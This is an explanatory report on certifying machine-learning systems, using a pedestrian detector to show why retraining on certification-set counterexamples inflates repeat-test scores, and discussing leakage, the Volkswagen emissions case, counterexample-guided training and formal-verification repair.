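# Handling counterexamples found in certification tests without overfitting the certification set

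## What a certification set is and what a failed test leaves to decide

Certifying a machine-learning system means deciding, based on evidence, that it meets a stated requirement. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which an assessor runs the system on a set of cases, counts the correct results and compares the count with a threshold. A failed test identifies specific cases that the system gets wrong, and developers want those cases so they can repair it. But the assessor was going to use the same cases to test the repaired system, and a developer who has studied them may produce a system that does better on them but not on other cases.

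Suppose a car has a pedestrian detector, a component that marks the people in camera images, and it must handle at least 90% of cases correctly. A case is one image from one approach to a crossing, and the detector handles it correctly if it marks every person on or close to the crossing and marks nobody who is not there. The developer builds the detector, retrains it and resubmits it. The certifier, which may be an outside body or a separate team in the developer's own organisation, runs the certification test and decides on it. The certification set is the 200 cases that the certifier keeps apart from development for this test.

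Real requirements have more parts than a single figure of 90%, though that figure is enough to show the problem. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% and may miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector also may not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

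That figure refers to the operating distribution, which is the range of cases the detector will meet in use, with their frequencies. Its true pass rate is the share of those cases it handles correctly. That rate covers images that no camera has taken yet, so the certifier can only estimate it from a sample. Nobody can write the distribution down as a formula, so Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a description in words of how to gather one random case at a time, precise enough that independent engineers would understand it the same way.

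How often each condition occurs matters as much as the range of conditions. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, gives the example of a scratch detector for metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. The detector can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Similarly, if nine in ten approaches happen by day, a pedestrian detector could meet its 90% requirement and still be useless at night. A certifier who finds that unacceptable needs a separate requirement for night.

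### The three data sets of AMLAS

The certification set is one of several data sets in a project, each with different rules. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely cited method from the University of York. A project that follows AMLAS goes through six stages to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. One stage produces three separate data sets.

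Developers use development data to create the model. It includes training data, from which the model learns, and validation data, on which they compare different settings. They use internal test data to check a candidate model on cases that played no part in creating it. If the model does poorly, they keep working on it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a team that finds its model less accurate than expected, looks through the misclassified images, notices that bright sunlight causes a disproportionate share of the errors, and collects more sunlit images. This is uncontroversial because the team uses the internal test only for its own decisions.

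Verification data is used only after the development team considers the model fit for release. People sufficiently independent of the developers run the check and log how they kept the data from the development team, since developers who know the cases can fix those without fixing the general fault. The degree of independence needed depends on how critical the model is, and may require separate teams or separate organisations.

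Verification data thus serves as a certification set. The developer may use the other two collections freely. This report calls both of them development data, meaning everything available for training, tuning and internal testing, which is a wider sense than AMLAS gives the term.

AMLAS and the pedestrian example select test cases differently. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), the journal version of AMLAS, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. For a road-sign detector, they add images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Such a set can show whether a model holds up in difficult conditions, but it cannot estimate the true pass rate, because fog is more common in the set than on the road. A model that scores 88% on it might perform much better in ordinary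 traffic. The 200 pedestrian cases are instead a random sample from the operating distribution, as the statistics of the pass decision require.

### How many correct cases make a pass

If the certifier passed every detector that got 180 of the 200 cases right, a detector with a true pass rate of 89%, which does not meet the requirement, would pass more than a third of the time. This is because a random sample is sometimes easier than the traffic it represents. The certifier therefore needs a margin, which it can set with a binomial test.

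The test starts from the assumption that the detector is not good enough, with a true pass rate of 90% at best. It then gives the probability that such a detector would do as well as this one did, or better, by luck. For x correct cases out of n, and a true rate of exactly 90%, that probability is

p = Σ C(n, k) · 0.9^k · 0.1^(n−k), summed over k from x to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. If p falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the certifier rejects the assumption and the detector passes.

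Schweighofer and colleagues work this out for a 90% requirement and an observed accuracy of 94%. With 94 correct cases out of 100, p is 0.117. A detector with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well in almost 12% of tests, so the result does not establish a rate above 90%. With 188 correct out of 200, the observed accuracy is the same, but p falls to 0.032 and the detector passes. The lower bound of the confidence interval also rises, from 88.5% with 100 cases to 90.4% with 200. The pedestrian detector therefore needs at least 188 correct cases to pass, since 187 would give a p of 0.057.

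The formula holds only if the cases are independent. Two hundred frames from one drive past the same three people would carry far less information than two hundred independent frames, which is why the example allows one image per approach. The cases must also be independent of the training. One typical mistake that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen is splitting images from a single video sequence between the training and test data.

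This procedure puts the burden of proof on the developer. A detector with a true pass rate of 94%, well above the requirement, would still miss the mark of 188 about four times in ten. The certifier could fail fewer such detectors by accepting weaker evidence, but would then pass more detectors that fall short of the requirement. A larger sample reduces both errors. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that only a rejection of the starting assumption is a meaningful result, so a fail means the detector has not been shown to be good enough. Developers who fail narrowly will often have a fair case for another attempt.

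Now suppose the detector gets 176 of the 200 cases right, or 88%. The p-value is 0.855, so the detector fails. Even this score leaves some doubt, because a detector that is exactly 90% accurate would do as badly or worse about one time in five. But the certifier has no grounds for passing the detector, and now has 24 images on which it missed a person or marked one who wasn't there.

### Where counterexamples come from

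Each of the 24 images is a counterexample, a specific case that the system handles incorrectly. No single image shows that the system fails the requirement, because a 90% requirement tolerates some failures. Counterexamples can also come from a deliberate search or an attempted mathematical proof, and how much one can infer from them depends on their origin.

These 24 failures came from a random sample, so their share of the set, 12%, is an estimate of how often the detector will fail in use. If many of them show people against a low sun, then low sun probably accounts for many of the failures on the road, though 24 is a small number to reason from.

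A search for failures, which engineers call falsification, gives up that connection in order to find faults faster. An optimisation or reinforcement-learning program uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones that are more likely to make the system fail. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), engineers used the VerifAI toolkit to shift their sampling of simulated scenarios towards failures, and after around 1,200 runs nearly all the samples came from failure-prone conditions. The proportion of failures in such a collection reflects how well the search worked, not how often an aircraft would leave the centreline in service. The failures may also lack variety. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification tends to converge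 on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

Engineers can estimate how often failures would occur in operation from a skewed sample if they know how much they skewed it. In importance sampling, they draw difficult cases more often than these would occur in operation, then weight each result by the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in the sample. A failure that is ten times as likely in the sample as in operation counts for a tenth. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error guarantee for a finite number of samples. Nessler and colleagues accept changing the test distribution this way in principle, but only with a strong mathematical argument for the individual application. Failures from an unrecorded search cannot meet that condition because their probabilities in the sample are unknown.

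In formal verification, an engineer states a property and a program tries to prove it for every input in a region. The property might be, for example, that no change of up to a given size in an image's pixels will make the detector miss the pedestrian. If the property is false, the program typically returns an input that breaks it. One such input is enough to disprove the property, whereas a single failure in random testing can't show that a detector falls short of a 90% requirement. However, the input doesn't show how often failures occur, and no camera may ever record that pattern of pixels.

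Proof is attractive because testing on examples can never cover everything. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) makes this precise for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and for a class of simple circuits. If the model has even slightly more capacity than the task needs, such as one extra attention head in its final layer, there are exponentially many wrong functions close to the right one, and any test set of manageable size may fail to expose them. This is a worst-case result over all the functions a model could represent, and training may well favour the harmless ones. It doesn't undermine the binomial test, which supports a claim about a rate rather than a guarantee for every input.

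For a pedestrian detector, proof can currently only supplement testing. Paterson and colleagues report that the techniques do not scale to many of the networks in industrial use. The properties that can be proved may also have little to do with the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues point out that users learn little about how a network behaves in rain from knowing that it tolerates changes of less than 0.06 in the pixel values of one image. The decision about the detector therefore rests on the 200 cases, and the difficulty of deciding what to do next comes from them too.

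### Two interests and four answers

In ordinary software, a failed test can often lead a programmer to the faulty lines. A learned model has no such lines, and it is hard to tell from a failure what change would fix it, so the images themselves would help the developer most in repairing the fault. The failure report is whatever the certifier tells the developer after a failed test. It may be the single word "failed", or all 24 images with the correct answers marked. A report between these extremes may give a failure category, a description such as "pedestrians in low sun" that covers many possible cases without identifying any of the 200.

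The certifier needs a second test whose score again estimates the detector's true pass rate. By then the developer will have changed the detector in response to the failure report. If those changes raise its score on the same test above its true pass rate, the excess is adaptive overfitting, and the certifier would be passing a detector that does not meet the required pass rate in traffic.

Engineers and statisticians have proposed four ways to proceed:

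- The certifier hands over the counterexamples and the developer trains on them, much as *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) adds misclassified images to the training set in repeated rounds.
- The certifier draws a fresh set for every attempt, independent of all earlier sets and of all feedback given so far, in keeping with TÜV AUSTRIA's demand for new random samples.
- The certifier reports only the general characteristics of the failures, as failure categories, and keeps the cases secret.
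- The certifier uses the same 200 cases again but strictly limits how much the developer learns from each attempt.

A certifier can also combine these options, for instance by releasing all 200 cases to developers and testing the repaired detector on a fresh set. The released cases become a retired set, which can no longer be used for certification.

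## Why retraining on certification failures invalidates the repeat test

Suppose the certifier hands over all 24 images with the correct answers marked. The developer adds them to the training data, retrains the detector and resubmits it. The certifier reruns the same 200 cases, and this time the detector gets them all right.

That result gives the certifier no grounds for a certificate. A test score estimates the true pass rate only if the system is independent of the test cases, and retraining on the counterexamples makes the detector depend on them. So the second score, however high it is, no longer estimates how the detector will do in traffic.

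### Why the score needs an independent detector

A detector is independent of the certification set if the developer would have produced the same detector whichever 200 cases the certifier had drawn. The certifier can ensure this by drawing the cases after the developer submits the detector, or by drawing them earlier and keeping them hidden from the developer until then. The binomial test requires this independence because it treats the detector as fixed and the sample as random.

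Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) state in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* that standard statistics can show that a test score represents real-world performance well, provided the model is independent of the test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise bases its analysis on a classifier that the modeller chose without any contact with the test data. That analysis no longer applies if the modeller picks a second classifier after seeing how the first one did. Strictly speaking, the book concludes, the set "can never be a true test set again".

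The word "only" in the first premise is slightly too strong. If a developer could choose only from a small or simple class of models, even the score on the training data would be close to the true pass rate, because no model in the class could do much better on that data than in the world. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. Buchsbaum and colleagues consider it for this kind of product, a pedestrian recognition system that a carmaker wants to license, and doubt that it would work. Testing the finished system would no longer be enough, because the certifier would have to verify that the manufacturer never tried a solution outside the permitted class during development.

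Neural networks can also memorise the examples used to test them. To see how far overfitting could go, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks directly on their test data. Every network design reached 100% accuracy on both image-type benchmarks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. The smallest network had 1,285 adjustable parameters and memorised about 736 test examples. When the team trained the same design properly, on separate data, it got about 54% of its test examples right. A pedestrian detector is normally thousands of times larger and could easily memorise 24 images.

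### How retraining breaks the independence

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) writes the dependence as a formula. For the two detectors it reads

H₂ = U(H₁, g(H₁, D)),

where H₁ is the detector that failed, D is the certification set, g is whatever the certifier reports about the results, and U is everything the developer does in response. The second detector is a function of the test set. If the certifier had drawn other cases, the developer would have received other failures and built another detector.

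For T models that developers fix in advance, a test set of at least

ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

cases keeps all T scores within ε of the true rates, with a probability of 1 − δ. With two models, 200 cases and a probability of 95%, ε comes to about 10.5 percentage points. This is cruder than the binomial test, but it holds for both models at once. It doesn't hold when the second model depends on the first one's results, and then the gap between score and true rate has no such limit.

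What the certifier's report g contains determines how strongly the second detector, H₂, depends on the certification set D. If the report were the same whatever happened in the test, the developer could learn nothing from it and H₂ would still be independent of D. The single word "failed" reveals little about D, but twenty-four images with their correct answers reveal much more. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for reusing a test set safely when the feedback is controlled.

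Retraining on the 24 images may barely change the detector, since the training data contains tens of thousands of others. But then the detector will still fail most of the 24, and the developer will weight them more heavily or train for longer until it no longer does. From then on, the detector's results on these images are caused by training that may not affect its results elsewhere in traffic.

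### The detector that memorises its failures

The first score of 88% was only an estimate, but suppose it equals the detector's true pass rate. Suppose also that retraining only made the detector memorise the 24 images it failed. The detector now answers those correctly and treats every other image as it did before, so it scores 200 out of 200. No camera will ever record those 24 images again, pixel for pixel, so the true pass rate in traffic is still 88%.

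With 200 correct cases the sum in the binomial test has a single term:

p = 0.9^200 ≈ 0.0000000007,

or about 7 in 10 billion. The corresponding lower confidence bound is 98.5%, more than ten points above the truth. No set of 200 cases can produce stronger evidence than this, and here it means nothing. The calculation assumes that the certifier picked the images without regard to the detector. The certifier did pick them that way for the first test. For the second test the developer fitted the detector to the images, so the chance of 200 correct answers was 100%, whatever the true pass rate.

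On 200 images not used in its training, the same detector would reach the pass mark of 188 about once in 280 tests.

### Deleting or replacing the failed cases

Removing the 24 images that the developer has seen and scoring the detector on the other 176 doesn't fix the test, because those 176 are the ones the old detector got right. Without any retraining, the old detector would now score 176 out of 176 and pass with a p-value of about 9 in a billion, only because its failures had been removed. The retrained detector started from the old one and will mostly give the same answers, so its high score on these images is no more informative.

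The 176 cases still have one use, as a regression test. Retraining sometimes makes a model worse at things it could do before, and a detector that now misses people it used to find will score lower on these cases. But the test can't show that the rate of failure in traffic has fallen, because it contains no case on which the old detector failed.

The certifier could go a step further and draw 24 new images at random to fill the gap. If the memorising detector keeps its old passes, its expected score is

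(176 + 0.88 × 24) / 200 = 98.6%.

The retrained detector needs to get only 12 of the 24 new images right to reach 188, and one with a true pass rate of 88% would fall short less than once in a million tests. Even a detector that got half of all new images wrong would pass more often than not, as long as it still got the old 176 right. The new images are valid evidence because the developer has never seen them, but they are too few to outweigh the 176 that the certifier kept because the old detector had passed them. They are also too few to certify a detector on their own. Even 24 correct answers out of 24 give a p-value of 0.08, and a detector would need 29 without an error to get below 0.05.

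Replacing the failed images with similar ones, such as a new low-sun image for each low-sun failure, does not make the repeat test valid either. The detector would score lower if the fault remained, so the certifier might well catch a detector that had memorised the failed images. But the score would depend on how closely the new images resembled the old ones, which the certifier would have to judge, and it would not estimate the true pass rate.

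### The worst case for a known test

How far could the score and the true pass rate drift apart? Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that there is no limit short of complete failure. Their Lemma 1 concerns a task T that assigns a correct answer to every input in an infinite set X, with at least two possible answers. Let S be any finite set of test inputs, and let μ be any distribution over X, such as the operating distribution. Then there is a model M that gives the correct answer on every input in S and for which

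μ({x : M(x) ≠ T(x)}) = 1 − μ(S).

The left side is the share of cases in use that M gets wrong, and the right side is the share not in the test. M therefore fails on everything outside the test set.

We can prove the equation by constructing M to give the correct answer for every input in S and a wrong answer for every other input, which is always possible because there are at least two answers. For the pedestrian detector, M would store the 200 images with their correct markings and answer wrongly for any other image. If none of the 200 will ever recur in traffic, μ(S) is zero, so M has a score of 100% and a true pass rate of 0%.

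The set of possible digital images is finite, because a camera has finitely many pixels and each pixel has finitely many possible values. The construction still works for a finite X as long as the test covers a negligible part of it, as a test of 200 images does.

The lemma is compatible with the binomial test because they apply to different orders of events. If the developer fixes the detector before the certifier draws the sample, most samples of 200 cases give a score close to the true pass rate. When the developer receives the test cases before building the detector, this no longer holds, because for any fixed sample there is some detector whose score is far from its true pass rate. Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result, whereas statistical learning theory analyses the typical case. A developer who retrains in good faith won't end up with M. But the lemma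 rules out any certificate based only on a perfect score on a known list of cases, because M would also get that score.

### The Volkswagen emissions test

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that, much like M, behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. Buchsbaum and colleagues use this case as their main example. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, manufacturers are legally required to certify to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet the emission standards, and every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate of conformity.

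Official records confirm the example. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, using a fixed sequence of speeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a press release from January 2017, describes software that recognised "the standard published drive cycles". When the car's inputs matched one of these cycles, the software switched to a mode that met the limits for nitrogen oxides. At other times it cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016, and reports emissions of up to 40 times the limit for 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times for 3.0-litre engines.

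Regulators could have repeated the official test on Volkswagen's cars indefinitely without finding anything wrong, because the software recognised the test. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars on the road that differed substantially from the laboratory results. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen then gave regulators evasive answers for more than 18 months. In 2014 its engineers also made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel.

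Buchsbaum and colleagues also cite press reports that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving; the German test lasted 20 minutes. The evidence for this is weaker than in the Volkswagen case, where the company pleaded guilty.

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a developer who retrains on 24 images usually doesn't mean to deceive, but in both cases the test result depends on the product having been fitted to known test conditions. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that this need not be malicious, because people judged by a measure can gradually come to treat it as the definition of quality. A team that spends three months correcting the results on 24 images may sincerely believe it has been working on pedestrian safety.

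### Leakage without the test images

The certifier might now forbid the developer to train on the 24 images and let the team look at them only to understand what went wrong. This rule would stop plain memorisation of the files but would not restore the test's independence. Nessler and colleagues require that no information about the test samples reach the training process, whether through correlated training data or the engineers' knowledge. They call any violation cheating and regard the results as invalid.

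The simplest way round the ban is to train on near-duplicates, such as the next frame from the same video sequence. This obeys the rule, but the detector may learn the scene just as well. A similar problem arises in pathology, where several tissue samples can come from one patient. Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits*, warn that results come out too high when the same patients appear in the training and test data. Comparing file names or even pixels won't find such overlaps. The certifier would need to know where and when the developer took every training image.

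Synthetic variants of failed images cause the same problem. A program can take a failed image, add rain, shift the brightness or move the pedestrian, and produce hundreds of training images from it. Much research on testing neural networks generates variants this way from an original input, called a seed. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) examined how papers in this field evaluate their repairs. Of the nine that retrained a model, seven measured the improvement on the same seeds they had used to make the retraining data. The other two kept part of the test set apart for the evaluation. None followed what the review considers ideal practice, which is to take the seeds for retraining from the training data and keep the test set for measuring the result. The improvements reported in those seven papers may be real, but a model that had merely learned the seeds would have produced them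 too.

A developer can tune a system to the certification set without training on any of its images. They change the learning rate, the detection threshold or the network design, check the 24 failures after each change and keep the version that fixes the most. Asif and colleagues describe this as overfitting through indirect use of the test set, and compare it to the false discoveries scientists make when they run many tests and report the best. As a rough estimate, if a developer tried 20 versions, each with a true pass rate of exactly 90% and therefore a 3.2% chance of reaching 188, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be 48%.

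Real versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure. Fregonara and colleagues found only slight inflation when they chose among 30 random settings by test score. They also point out that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set because it ignores earlier results. An engineer who studies the failures and adjusts the next version is using those results.

The engineers will still remember the failures. Someone who has seen 24 of them, many against a low sun, will think about low sun when choosing a camera exposure or ordering new training images. This is good engineering and may improve the detector a great deal, but the old certification set will tend to exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the low-sun images on which the detector fails make up 4% of traffic. A set of 200 cases would contain 8 of them on average, but this one happens to contain 12.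 If the team fixes the fault completely, the true pass rate rises four points, from 88% to 92%. The score on the old set rises six points, from 176 out of 200 to 188, and the detector passes. On 200 new images, a detector with a true pass rate of 92% would pass less than one time in five.

This detector does meet the requirement, so nobody has certified a bad product. But repeating the test on the same sample tends to overstate how much a detector has improved. Developers repair the faults that stand out in the failures they have seen, and a fault stands out partly because the sample happened to contain too many examples of it. A fault that the sample missed by chance causes no failures in either test, so the team has no reason to work on it.

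No contract or audit can reliably exclude all of these routes. Nessler and colleagues conclude that if certifiers used a fixed test set for commercially important decisions, nobody could ever rule out that some information from it had leaked into training.

### The detector may really be better

A developer can fairly object that retraining on the 24 images probably improves the detector, since models improve by training on their mistakes and these images came from real traffic. The developer may well be right. The argument does not imply that the true pass rate stays at 88% after retraining, and the memorising detector is an extreme case chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

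The repeat test would give the same result if the developer were wrong. A detector that has memorised the 24 images and one that has learned to see people against a low sun, with a true pass rate of 96%, may both score 200 out of 200. A perfect score is evidence that the detector has learned to see people against a low sun only if such a detector is more likely to achieve it than one that has memorised the images, and the memorising detector is certain to achieve it. A certifier who already thought the repair had probably worked can still think so, but the repeat test gives no further reason to.

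A poor result would be more informative. If the retrained detector still missed 15 of the images it had trained on, or failed dozens it used to get right, the certifier could reasonably conclude that the repair had gone badly. The certifier can therefore use the repeat test to reject a detector, but not to pass one.

The developer may also have other evidence, such as better results on internal test data unrelated to the 24 images. This evidence could justify another attempt, but it doesn't replace the certification test, because the developer selected the data and was free to tune the detector on them. The burden of proof is still on the developer in the second attempt, and the developer must demonstrate any improvement on cases that weren't used to achieve it.

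## The case for training on counterexamples

A certifier who keeps the 24 failed images secret protects the next test, but the developer must then repair the detector without the images that would help most. A detector learns little from most of its training images because it already handles them correctly. Each failed image contains something the detector did not learn from tens of thousands of others. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* gives this as the reason that training on misclassified images works better than training on altered copies of existing training images.

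Some failures are also so rare that they may not turn up again. Suppose one of the 24 images shows a person lying on the crossing after a fall, a scene that occurs once in 5,000 approaches. A new random set of 200 cases would have about a 4% chance of containing such a scene, and a developer would have to collect about 15,000 random images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* reports an extreme example, an experiment with 150 small transformers trained to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit binary numbers. Ten of them passed extensive checks but still made errors on a held-out pool of about 3.1 million examples, and no two erred on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would therefore expose all ten, but anyone who did not know where the errors were would have to draw 3,010,601 examples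 at random, about 96% of the pool, for a 95% chance of catching every model. Half of the ten failed on about five examples or fewer, so these errors were far rarer than any that a set of 200 images is likely to reveal.

There is also a duty to repair a known danger. A detector can fail 12 of the 200 cases and still pass, and a scene that occurs once in 5,000 approaches changes its true pass rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the certifier knows that the detector misses the fallen pedestrian but does not tell the developer, the developer may repair the more common failures, pass the next test and sell a car that does not brake for a person lying in front of it.

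### How counterexample-guided training works

The team behind *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in road images. They wrote a program that pastes one to three cars onto a road background. Fourteen numbers describe each picture, including the background, the positions of the cars, the brightness and the contrast. Because the program places the cars itself, it knows the correct answer for every picture. The method then runs in a loop:

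1. A sampler chooses the fourteen numbers, and the program produces the picture.
2. The detector processes the picture. If its precision (the share of its detections that are real cars) or its recall (the share of real cars that it detects) is below 75%, the program keeps the picture as a counterexample.
3. The program enters the picture's features in an error table, with columns such as car model, type of road and brightness.
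4. An analysis of the table finds features that recur among the failures, and the sampler chooses more pictures with those features.
5. The developers add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain the detector and start again.

The program found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts when guided by the error table, compared with 103 using purely random sampling. The table can also be used to find possible explanations for the detector's errors, though these need checking. In one batch of 500 counterexamples, the team noticed 13 that combined a forest road, a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera, and concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. Thirteen pictures are weak evidence for that unless we also know how often the detector handled the same combination correctly.

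In the main experiment, the team trained the detector on 1,500 pictures. On 750 other random pictures, it had 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall. The team then generated 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of each batch to the training data and kept the other half for testing. Training on counterexamples raised precision on these test sets by an average of 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on the sampling method. Conventional augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised it by about 5 points.

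These gains probably overstate the benefit. The team chose every test picture because the original detector did badly on it, so almost any other detector of similar quality would have done better on them. The comparison with conventional augmentation partly corrects for this. But the team did not try adding the same number of randomly chosen new pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the value of counterexamples from the value of more varied data.

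The random pictures provide a fairer measure. After three rounds of the loop, the detector that did best on the counterexamples had 99.7% precision and recall on the original 750, a gain of just over one percentage point on each. Counterexamples also became harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard this as an informal sign of growing assurance, but it applies only to scenes the program can produce, which contain 36 car models and no pedestrians.

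Although this work is the usual reference for training on counterexamples, the team retrained on one half of the batch and always tested on the other, so the reported score never came from pictures used in retraining. They could do this because their program generated as many pictures as they wanted, whereas the certifier has only 24 failed images from real traffic.

### Repairing a condition instead of a case

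A developer who receives the image of the fallen pedestrian can add that one image to the training data or work on what it has in common with other possible failures. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) favour the broader approach in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA. They criticise the common practice of waiting for a deployed system to fail and patching each failure as it appears. They argue that developers should instead map the conditions a system must handle, based on written requirements such as driving rules, and use each failure to find the condition that needs work.

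Chang and colleagues' main example is a fatal 2023 crash in which a car with automated driving hit a parked fire engine. In 2025 a car from the same manufacturer failed to respond properly to a stopped school bus with its lights on. They infer that the manufacturer had fixed the problem with fire engines but not the general problem of stopping for public service vehicles with people nearby. The example is weaker than they suggest. Their only evidence for the first fix is that no further crashes with fire engines were reported. According to the headlines of the news reports they cite, the two cars were also running different products, Autopilot and FSD, and the second car knocked down child-sized dummies.

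Their mathematical argument is clearer. Suppose there are M scenarios that a system gets wrong, and each round of use reveals one scenario at random. If the developer repairs only the scenario in question, and succeeds with probability p_R, the expected number of rounds until all M are repaired is

E[T_R] = (M / p_R) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M).

If the scenarios fall into K equal groups with a common cause, and the developer tries to repair a whole group each time, with a lower probability of success p_P, the expected number is

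E[T_P] = (K / p_P) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Repairing single cases takes about 15,000 rounds with 1,000 scenarios and p_R = 0.5, while repairing groups takes about 2,100 rounds with 100 groups and p_P = 0.25. Most of the difference comes from waiting for unrepaired scenarios to turn up. Late in the process, the developer has already repaired nearly every scenario that turns up, and the last faulty scenario alone takes an average of 2,000 rounds.

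Chang and colleagues assume in their model that all scenarios are equally common and that no repair breaks anything else, and they report no experiment with a real system. If every failure has its own cause, the advantage disappears. They also accept that an urgent failure may need an immediate, targeted fix. Their argument is about what a developer should do with a counterexample, and it gives no reason to withhold it. If anything, a rare failure that someone has already found is more valuable because the last scenarios take so long to appear.

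### Counterexamples from a failed proof

With formal verification, a developer can train on counterexamples and then repeat the same check. AMLAS withholds verification data from the development team, but it allows counterexamples from a failed proof to inform new requirements, new data and further training.

In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis from the University of Padua, Muraro (2025) alternates between searching for counterexamples and retraining networks on them. The 40 small networks in the study advise an aircraft whether to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft. One property requires a strong right turn if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left. A program called Marabou searches the inputs the property covers for one where the network gives different advice. If it finds one, Muraro changes the network's output for that input by the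 smallest amount that satisfies the property, makes ten training points from the result, retrains briefly and runs Marabou again.

All 40 networks eventually satisfied the property, after an average of 11 rounds. Two needed only one round, and one needed 57. Until a network was right throughout the region, Marabou could always find another input where it was wrong, so memorising the corrected points would not have helped. A completed proof covers every input in the region, however the network came to satisfy the property, so it does not need to be independent of the training data as a random test does.

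However, the proof shows only that the network satisfies the property as formally written. The verbal description of Muraro's property covers any close aircraft approaching from the left, but the formula covers only distances between 250 and 400 feet and a 0.3-degree range of headings, almost exactly head-on. A network could not pass the proof by memorising individual points, but training could make it correct inside that narrow region and leave it wrong one degree outside, and the proof would still be valid.

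An engineer can also formalise the wrong requirement. The description of another of Muraro's properties calls for a strong right turn, but the line that defines the required output specifies a strong left turn. This may be a slip in writing up the thesis, but a verification program could prove either version. Muraro notes that this property and its mirror image differ from the behaviour in the training data. The networks needed about 45 rounds to learn them, compared with 11 for the property above. The loop will train a network to satisfy whatever formula the engineer supplies, including one that contradicts the data.

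Repairs in one region can do harm elsewhere. When Muraro enforced six properties together, the networks lost an average of 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, but one fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, warn that retraining changes a controller's behaviour everywhere and may create new failures. Their method, ReachECO, avoids retraining and works on controllers that divide all situations into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each cell. When a proof fails, ReachECO changes the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. It may have to change the action in a cell several steps before the accident, because better braking at the last moment cannot save a car that is already going too fast to stop. Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair controllers in three simulated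 tasks.

They also point out that a failed proof does not show that a system is unsafe. To keep the calculation manageable, the program works with sets somewhat larger than the states the system can reach. If such a set overlaps with the dangerous states, the proof fails, even if the system would never reach them. A developer may therefore spend time repairing a fault that doesn't exist, whereas each of the 24 images shows a real mistake on a real scene.

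To prove the pedestrian requirement this way, an engineer would have to specify which combinations of pixel values show a person on the crossing, and a team that could do that would have little need to train a detector.

### Repairing answers until they pass hidden tests

Where no proof is possible, developers have to work with counterexamples from tests, and a system that passes those tests after repair may still be wrong. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, studied this with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model had to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are short patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. Each of the 30 tasks had 24 hidden test strings, 12 that a correct expression accepts and 12 that it rejects. After a failed attempt, the model saw up to four of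 the strings it had got wrong and tried again. It received no further training, but each new answer depended on the test results, as a retrained detector depends on them.

Given concrete counterexamples, the model solved 27 of the 30 tasks within four attempts. It solved 7 when the program reported only the number of failed checks, and 8 when the model was just told to reconsider its answer. This supports the view that counterexamples are the most useful feedback a developer can get. But the comparison measures success on the same hidden strings that supplied the feedback, so some of the advantage may come from fitting those strings.

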